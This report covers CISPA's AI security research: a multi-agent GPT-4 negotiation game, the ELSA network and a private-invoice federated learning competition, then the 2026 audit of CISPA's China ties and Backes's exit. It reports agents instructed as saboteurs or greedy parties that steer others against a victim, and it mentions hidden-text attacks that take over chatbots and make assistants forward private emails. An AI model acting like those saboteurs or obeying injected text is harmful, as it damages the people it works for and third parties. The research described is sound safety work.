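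When all the agents were cooperative, GPT-4 reached a successful deal in 81% of games and satisfied all six parties in 33%. The figures for GPT-3.5 were 20% and 8%. GPT-3.5 often proposed deals below its own minimum and revealed secret scores in a quarter of its public messages. GPT-4's 81% came from the best of six prompt structures, and the others scored between 15% and 60%, so part of the result may be due to luck or careful prompting. When the researchers raised the parties' minimums until only 17 deals qualified, GPT-4's success rate fell to 30%.

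They then gave some of the GPT-4 agents different goals:

| Setting | Successful final deals |
| --- | --- |
| All cooperative | 81% |
| Two greedy beneficiaries | 65% |
| One saboteur who chooses a victim | 63% |
| One saboteur with an assigned victim | 58% |
| One greedy party that wants more limits on the project | 57% |
| Greedy proposer | 27% |

With about 20 games per setting, the standard error of each rate is around 10 percentage points. The greedy proposer clearly did a lot of damage, but the effects of the other troublemakers could be partly chance, and the gap between the two kinds of saboteur is a single game. The transcripts are more informative here. The cooperative agents often sided with the majority against an obvious saboteur, but a saboteur's assigned victim ended up with fewer points, especially when the saboteur's wishes matched those of the proposer and the funder.

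These results are dated, since GPT-4 and Llama 3 are now several generations behind. The game is still useful because researchers can make it harder by changing the scores and minimums. It also tests whether one badly instructed agent can turn a group of well-behaved ones against somebody, which can't be tested in a conversation with a single chatbot.

### Work since 2025

In 2025 Fritz and his co-authors published the activity-based detector for hidden instructions, an attack that steals medical models that handle both images and text, and a method for certifying that explanations of image classifiers are robust to small changes in the image. The publication index *Mario Fritz* lists papers from later that year on generating synthetic genetic data with differential privacy, private federated learning for controlling local outbreaks of disease, and bias in language models.

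The group has also started using AI to forecast how AI will develop. It has worked on AI-assisted Delphi surveys, in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing what the others think. This work now contributes to the plans for ELSA's successor.

### How ELSA worked

ELSA, the European Lighthouse on Secure and Safe AI, helped pay for both the separation test and the negotiation game. Fritz coordinated the network, which started on 1 September 2022 with 26 founding members, including universities, research institutes and companies such as Nvidia and the French car supplier Valeo. The EU grant was €7,434,058.75, according to the University of Cagliari's *ELSA Project*. Research.fi's *European Lighthouse on Secure and Safe AI* lists CISPA's share as €3.43 million, or 46%. CISPA reported about €2.5 million in additional funding for the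 network from the United Kingdom and Switzerland.

ELSA grew out of ELLIS, the European Laboratory for Learning and Intelligent Systems, a network of AI researchers that runs joint research programmes, local units and a programme for doctoral students and postdocs. ELSA used all three instead of building its own. Fifteen more members, representing eleven ELLIS units, joined later, according to the University of Freiburg.

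The EU's research database, CORDIS, lists three "grand challenges" for the network:

- **Robustness guarantees and certification.** Researchers usually test a model by attacking it, which can only show that the attacks they tried have failed. A certificate is a proof that no change below a certain size, for instance to the pixels of a road sign, can alter the model's answer.
- **Private and robust collaborative learning at scale.** The aim is federated learning that neither leaks the participants' data nor lets a dishonest one ruin the model.
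- **Human-in-the-loop decision making.** A person who signs off on an AI's decisions needs enough information and authority to overrule it. This challenge brought in lawyers and ethicists as well as computer scientists.

The members worked on these in six application areas: health, autonomous driving, robotics, cybersecurity, multimedia and document intelligence (extracting information from documents). They set out their research plans in ELSA's *Facing the Grand Challenges of Secure and Safe AI* (2023) and put datasets and competitions for all six areas on a public platform.

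### A competition on private invoices

*NeurIPS 2023 Competition* (Tobaben, Souibgui and colleagues, 2024) describes the competition on document questions, a practical example of the second challenge. Companies that process invoices automatically need a model that can answer questions about them, such as how much to pay and to whom. No single company has enough invoices to train a good model, and none wants to share its invoices.

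The organisers, including Fritz, collected 336,842 questions and answers about 37,669 documents from 6,574 suppliers. They divided the training documents among ten simulated companies, each with different suppliers. All participants started from the same model, which has about 250 million parameters and processes both the text and the image of a page. The organisers scored answers by how closely their spelling matched the correct answer, with 1 for a perfect match and partial credit for near misses. This is more lenient than plain accuracy.

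In the first track, participants had to reduce the amount of data sent between the companies and the server while losing no more than 5% of the score on validation data. The organisers' own solution sent 44.65 gigabytes. Aashiq Muhamed, Kevin Kuo and Virginia Smith of Carnegie Mellon University won with 0.38 gigabytes and a score of 0.857, compared with 0.887 for the organisers. They used LoRA, a method that freezes most of a model and trains small add-on matrices. Each message then took only 13.7 megabytes, and they needed two companies per round, seven rounds and two directions:

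13.7 MB × 2 × 7 × 2 ≈ 384 MB

They later cut the total to 7.7 megabytes by training longer at a single company between messages and rounding the numbers they sent. The score was slightly better, at 0.867.

The second track added differential privacy, with budgets of ε = 1, 4 and 8 and δ = 0.00001. The guarantee covered all of a supplier's documents together, because a supplier's name and logo appear on many invoices and protecting each one separately would not have been enough. In the organisers' method, each selected company picks 50 suppliers at random, computes one update per supplier, and applies the usual cap and noise.

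| Entry | Score at ε = 1 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ragul N and Rintu Kutum, Ashoka University (winners) | 0.5854 | 0.6121 | 0.6225 |
| Takumi Fukami and colleagues (second place) | 0.5724 | 0.6018 | 0.6033 |
| Organisers | 0.4832 | 0.5024 | 0.5132 |

The winners also used LoRA, which trains fewer parameters and so adds less noise overall. Its smaller messages let them run 30 rounds instead of five. But 0.62 is far below the 0.89 that the best model reached without privacy, and too low for paying bills without a human check. ε = 8 is also a weak formal guarantee.

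Relaxing ε from 1 to 8 raised the winners' score by less than 0.04, while dropping privacy altogether adds about 0.27, so noise alone may not explain the gap. The second-placed team found after the deadline that its training algorithm had produced oversized updates, which lost useful information when the method shrank them to fit the cap. With a different algorithm, its score at ε = 1 rose to 0.5918, higher than the winning entry's. Better training methods could probably recover more of the loss.

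This track received six entries, compared with 13 for the first. The organisers checked the privacy proofs and the code by hand but did not attack the finished models, and small programming errors can void a privacy guarantee. In 2025 Fritz and others published a membership inference attack on models of this type, and the organisers planned a follow-up contest for attackers.

### What ELSA delivered

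ELSA's funding was originally due to end in August 2025, but the European Commission extended it by a year, to 31 August 2026 (Engel, 2025, *European research network of excellence "ELSA" extended until August 2026*). That date has passed, so ELSA has ended as an EU project.

CORDIS's *European Lighthouse on Secure and Safe AI*, the consortium's own report on the period up to February 2024, reports that the research was on schedule, the benchmark platform had been running since June 2023 and more than 120 papers had been published. By June 2025, Engel counted over 220 papers and twelve start-ups and small companies that had received €60,000 each. Angelov (2026) reports in *ELSA*, a set of slides from April 2026, that 80% of the papers appeared at top-tier venues and that the network produced more than 60 software packages and tools. Network members also advised the EU's AI Office and wrote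 an expert study on the technical side of Article 50 of the AI Act, which requires providers to make AI-generated content recognisable.

These figures show that the network was productive, but they come from the people who ran it. Paper counts also overstate a network's contribution, since authors thank every funder and many of the papers had other funding too. The separation test, for instance, also had a grant from the German research ministry. It is hard to tell which results would not exist without ELSA, but the shared datasets and competitions are the most likely, because single groups rarely have a reason to build and maintain them.

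The Commission's extension of ELSA is a mild endorsement and the closest thing to an outside assessment. The consortium had asked for the extension in its first report. The Commission apparently gave ELSA more time but little or no new money, since the grant listed for the full four years is about the same as the one announced at the start.

ELSA's successor is ELSIS, the European Lighthouse for Secure and Safe Intelligent Systems. Fritz coordinates it too, but the German research ministry funds it instead of the EU. It has more than 40 associated institutions and companies. According to CISPA's job advertisement *Postdoctoral Researcher in AI-Based Research Landscape Mapping, Retrieval Systems*, ELSIS will continue the three lines of research and maintain 14 public benchmarks, including some for large language models. According to a second CISPA advertisement, *Postdoctoral Researcher in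 AI-Based Technology Forecasting, Foresight & Trustworthy AI Policy*, the forecasting work will produce reports after two and three years on coming AI capabilities and threats, and at least four policy papers for regulators.

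## Why did Backes leave CISPA in 2026?

Backes left after a special audit of CISPA's links with China. The auditors reported serious failings in CISPA's research security and management, but found no proof that knowledge had reached China. Dorothee Bär, the federal research minister, presented the results to a parliamentary committee on 23 September 2026. Rhein-Zeitung's *Gründungsdirektor Backes verlässt das Cispa* (2026) reported Backes's departure the next day.

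The shareholders had already suspended him in June, and reinstating him after such a verdict would have been very hard. This is the most likely reason he left, although the timing doesn't prove it. It also doesn't show whether he resigned or the shareholders forced him out. Nobody has shown publicly that he passed on anything he should have kept secret.

### From the first warnings to the audit

Security agencies apparently told the research ministry in 2023 that they still had concerns about CISPA. Asar, Lübcke and colleagues (2026), Green members of the Bundestag, drew this conclusion from an answer the ministry gave in parliament. Their paper, *Forschungssicherheit in Deutschland*, is a list of written questions to the government with a short history of the case. The ministry reportedly responded to the concerns by asking CISPA for a research security strategy. CISPA presented its first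 one to the supervisory board on 10 June 2026, about three years after the warning. The ministry said CISPA had to implement it immediately and add concrete milestones by the next board meeting.

Eight days before that meeting, on 2 June, the ministry had announced the extra funding of about €45 million a year for CISPA. According to press reports cited by the Greens, the security agencies believed at the time that CISPA had failed to dispel fundamental concerns. The Greens asked whether the ministry knew this when it announced the money. The question is fair, because the increase doesn't start until 2029/30, which left plenty of time to settle the security problems first.

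On 18 June the business daily Handelsblatt published its allegations about CISPA and China. The ministry promised a swift review the next day, according to osna.fm's *German Research Ministry Demands Investigation into Cispa's Alleged Ties to China*. On 22 June the shareholders ordered an external audit by a forensic team from the accounting firm KPMG, released Backes from his operational duties until further notice, and paused CISPA's cooperation with China. They could revoke the release, so he formally remained director.

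It therefore seems that the newspaper report prompted the audit and that the agencies' warnings alone had not been enough. This is awkward for the ministry, which represented CISPA's main owner and funder throughout. Asar and colleagues asked what the ministry had done about the concerns between 2023 and June 2026, and whether KPMG would also examine its conduct on the supervisory board. When the results came out, the research policy journalist Jan-Martin Wiarda wrote in his Wiarda-Newsletter (2026) that many questions about Backes and about the ministry's role were still open.

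### The allegations

Handelsblatt reported that CISPA had worked with Chinese scientists linked to military circles and with universities that may be on US sanctions lists. In early July, Deutschlandfunk's radio report *Vorwürfe gegen das CISPA* (2026) repeated the claim that some CISPA researchers had ties to universities close to the Chinese military. The suspicion was that sensitive data and expertise on AI and cybersecurity could have reached China through such ties.

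The Greens also asked whether CISPA or its groups had received funds, directly or indirectly, from Chinese state programmes such as the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Major Project. They asked how many CISPA researchers had grants from the China Scholarship Council, a state body whose statutes, they wrote, require loyalty to the state. They also asked about joint papers on manipulating AI models, on backdoors (hidden triggers that make a system misbehave) and on weaknesses in firmware, the software built into devices. They wanted to know whether anyone had checked these papers against export-control and sanctions law before publication.

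These questions do not show that the answers would be damaging. The funding claim is particularly easy to misread. Joint papers usually list every co-author's funders, so a Chinese programme in the acknowledgements may have paid only the Chinese co-author.

The claim about staff drew the most attention. According to Löw (2026), in *Prüfbericht wirft IT-Forschungszentrum Cispa Mängel vor*, Handelsblatt reported that 18 of the 19 members of a group working on IT security, privacy and AI were of Chinese origin, and that another group, on machine learning and privacy, consisted entirely of Chinese scientists. Asar and colleagues identify the first group as Backes's own. Rupp, Jünger and colleagues (2026) repeat the figures in *Forschungssicherheit in der Helmholtz-Gemeinschaft*, a list of questions from the far-right AfD, and connect them with a 2017 Chinese law that can require citizens to work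 with the intelligence services.

A researcher's origin is not evidence of wrongdoing. The law applies to Chinese citizens, but the phrase "of Chinese origin" can include people with a German passport. The law also covers Chinese citizens at every other university, so it can't be used to identify which of them is a risk. A group leader who recruits through former students and colleagues can easily end up with a team mostly from one country, especially in machine learning, where China trains a large share of the world's researchers. A current post at a military university or a grant with obligations to the state would be much more relevant than a researcher's birthplace.

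The government told parliament very little during KPMG's audit. It first replied, apparently to the AfD, that the audit would examine to what extent information had flowed to China, according to the Bundestag's *Sonderprüfung zu Vorgängen am CISPA Helmholtz-Zentrum* (2026). In a second reply, apparently to the Greens, it declined to give details so as not to pre-empt the auditors, the Bundestag's *Kein neuer Stand zum möglichen Wissensabfluss im Fall CISPA* (2026) reported on 17 September.

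### What the auditors found

KPMG's final report was ready on 22 September, exactly three months after the shareholders had ordered the audit. According to Löw, the auditors concluded that CISPA had not adequately protected data and trade secrets, and that it had cooperated and published with risky people and institutions from China. In a harsher account, quoted in *CISPA entfacht Debatte über Forschungssicherheit* (Henschel, Soldato and Dreyer, 2026), Wiarda wrote that the centre's organisation and safeguards were "in no way" sufficient to protect trade secrets from unauthorised transfer abroad.

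The auditors' main question was whether security-relevant knowledge had left CISPA. They could neither confirm nor rule this out, because the data available at the centre did not allow a reliable answer. But the ways into its research network meant that knowledge could have flowed out at any time, and Bär said that the doors had, figuratively, stood wide open.

I think most security researchers would say that no one should take much comfort from the missing proof.

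Three months of searching found nothing, but CISPA's records of who opened and copied which files were too incomplete to settle the matter. The result is therefore only weak evidence of innocence, and it is no evidence of guilt. If the records had been complete, it would have been good evidence that nothing serious had happened.

The auditors confirmed one part of Handelsblatt's reporting, the part about risky partners. But Bär said the full report, about 400 pages long, had to be classified as confidential, so outsiders can't check who these partners were or how the auditors judged the risk. German research organisations use tools such as a tracker from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, which rates Chinese universities by their military ties. A university can get a poor rating without having misused anything it learned from a German partner.

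Few people are allowed to read the report. There is good reason to keep some of it secret, since a precise description of the security gaps would help another intruder, but that doesn't obviously apply to the conclusions about management or the ministry's supervision. Ronzheimer (2026) reported in *Maulkorb für Forschungspolitiker* that the Bundestag's research committee discussed the case again on 7 October without making any of its members' remarks public, and that the opposition criticised the secrecy. The federal government spent about €1.7 million on the audit, according to *Bund zahlt 1,7 Millionen Euro für Cispa-Sonderprüfung* (2026). That is equivalent to about 3% of CISPA's basic funding for 2025.

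### CISPA without Backes

In November only Kevin Streit, the administrative director, was left on the executive board, so it had nobody whose main job was the centre's science.

The federal government and Saarland are now reorganising CISPA. Markus Weißkopf of the news service Research.Table, whom Henschel and colleagues cite, expects power to move from the management to the shareholders, and so to politicians. The one concrete change Bär has announced is that her ministry will again fill its seat on the supervisory board itself. This should lead to faster decisions after security warnings. But it would not have been enough on its own, because the ministry apparently knew about the concerns in 2023 and CISPA still took until 2026 to present a strategy.

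The effect on the AI groups is less clear. Apart from Backes, their leaders have apparently stayed. The pause in cooperation with China probably affected AI research more than most other work at the centre, since both groups that Handelsblatt described work on privacy and machine learning. Recruitment may matter more in the long run. Backes hired many of CISPA's senior scientists, and good candidates may hesitate to join a centre that has no scientific director, or where they expect colleagues to treat their nationality as a security problem.

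### Who should see research on attacks?

Much of CISPA's AI research is about attacks. When Fritz and his co-authors showed how hidden text can take over a chatbot, they gave developers a reason to build defences but also gave criminals and intelligence services ideas. When researchers find a flaw in ordinary software, they can reduce the harm by telling the manufacturer first and publishing once the manufacturer has fixed it. Flaws in language models often can't be fully fixed, so a published attack may stay useful for much longer.

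Checks on research partners do little about this, because a military laboratory in China can read a published CISPA paper whoever wrote it. A partner inside the project also gets early access to the results, working code, and practical skill from failed attempts. If a team finds a way to make a widely used assistant forward private emails and gives the manufacturer 90 days to respond, every co-author has the finding during that time, when it is very useful to a spy. Research security can do the most good in this period.

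Marc Henrichmann, a Christian Democrat who chairs the parliamentary committee overseeing the intelligence services, did not draw this line. In osna.fm's *German Politicians Worry Over CISPA's China Ties Amid Security Concerns*, he said that if researchers connected to the Chinese military are involved in published findings on vulnerabilities, attacks on AI and disinformation, this is a security matter of the highest priority. He has a point about the skills and early access such researchers gain. But the Chinese military could read the published findings just as easily if all the authors were German.

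Bär's image of open doors refers to network access, where the case for action is strong. Better access controls protect unpublished code and other people's trade secrets, and they barely hinder research. She has also called for more professional research security across Germany, especially for dual-use technology, which has both civilian and military uses. This is harder to apply at CISPA, where almost any study of an attack could count as dual-use. A workable rule would have to distinguish, for example, between a general method for measuring what a model leaks and a working attack on an unpatched product. Export-control law offers limited help because EU rules generally exempt basic research and information that is already public.

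Backes replied on LinkedIn that exchanging information within deliberately chosen scientific collaborations is the main purpose of science, and is neither a flaw nor a breach. This fits what he said years earlier about research without borders, and he is right that a co-author who learns a result has not stolen it. But his argument covers only what researchers chose to share, not the finding that CISPA left its network and trade secrets poorly protected. It also depends on choosing partners carefully, and the auditors criticised how CISPA chose them too.

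Wiarda reported the audit's harsh findings himself, but he is worried about the reaction. An unpublished "10-point plan" for stronger research security has been circulating, and he wrote that carrying it out would be an attack on the autonomy of research institutions. The dual-use problem partly supports him, because judging whether an attack method is dangerous takes expertise that researchers have and ministry officials mostly lack. But CISPA had that expertise and considerable autonomy, and its safeguards were still inadequate. Institutions could keep deciding what to study and publish, while outsiders check whether they control access and record why they accepted a partner.

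osna.fm's *German Science Leaders Demand Stricter Due Diligence for Chinese Research Partnerships* reports that Melanie Maas-Brunner, a former BASF executive who heads a foundation supporting German research, called for clear guidelines on working with China. Henschel and colleagues quote Alicia Hennig, a China expert who sees a certain inertia about the risks of such work in academia, where the ideal of open science still dominates. Open science is a good reason to publish results, but it does not require researchers to share everything with every partner before publication.

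In June, the Social Democrat Johannes Schätzl wanted parliament to scrutinize the case, and Saarland's Christian Democrats planned to take it to a state committee, according to osna.fm's *Security Scrutiny*. In July, Handelsblatt reported on other German researchers with sensitive contacts in China. *Politiker fordern Sicherheitschecks für Forschungseinrichtungen* (2026) reported that by late September, politicians from the SPD, CDU and Greens were demanding a nationwide review of research security.

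Germany had started to build a national system for research security before the scandal. In May 2025 the Wissenschaftsrat, a council that advises the federal and state governments on science, published a position paper on science and security. It covered security-relevant research and unwanted outflows of knowledge, according to the Bundestag's *Maßnahmen zur Forschungssicherheit und zum Aufbau einer nationalen Plattform für Forschungssicherheit* (2025). Wiarda considers the 10-point plan incompatible with the council's recommendations. In December 2025 the federal government, the states and the main science organisations agreed on the outlines of a National Platform for Research Security, according to questions by members of parliament in a Bundestag (2026) paper. The Wissenschaftsrat (2026) has taken on the platform's service office, and the steering body has held its first meeting. Under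 the timetable in a Bundestag paper, the platform should be fully operational from January 2027.
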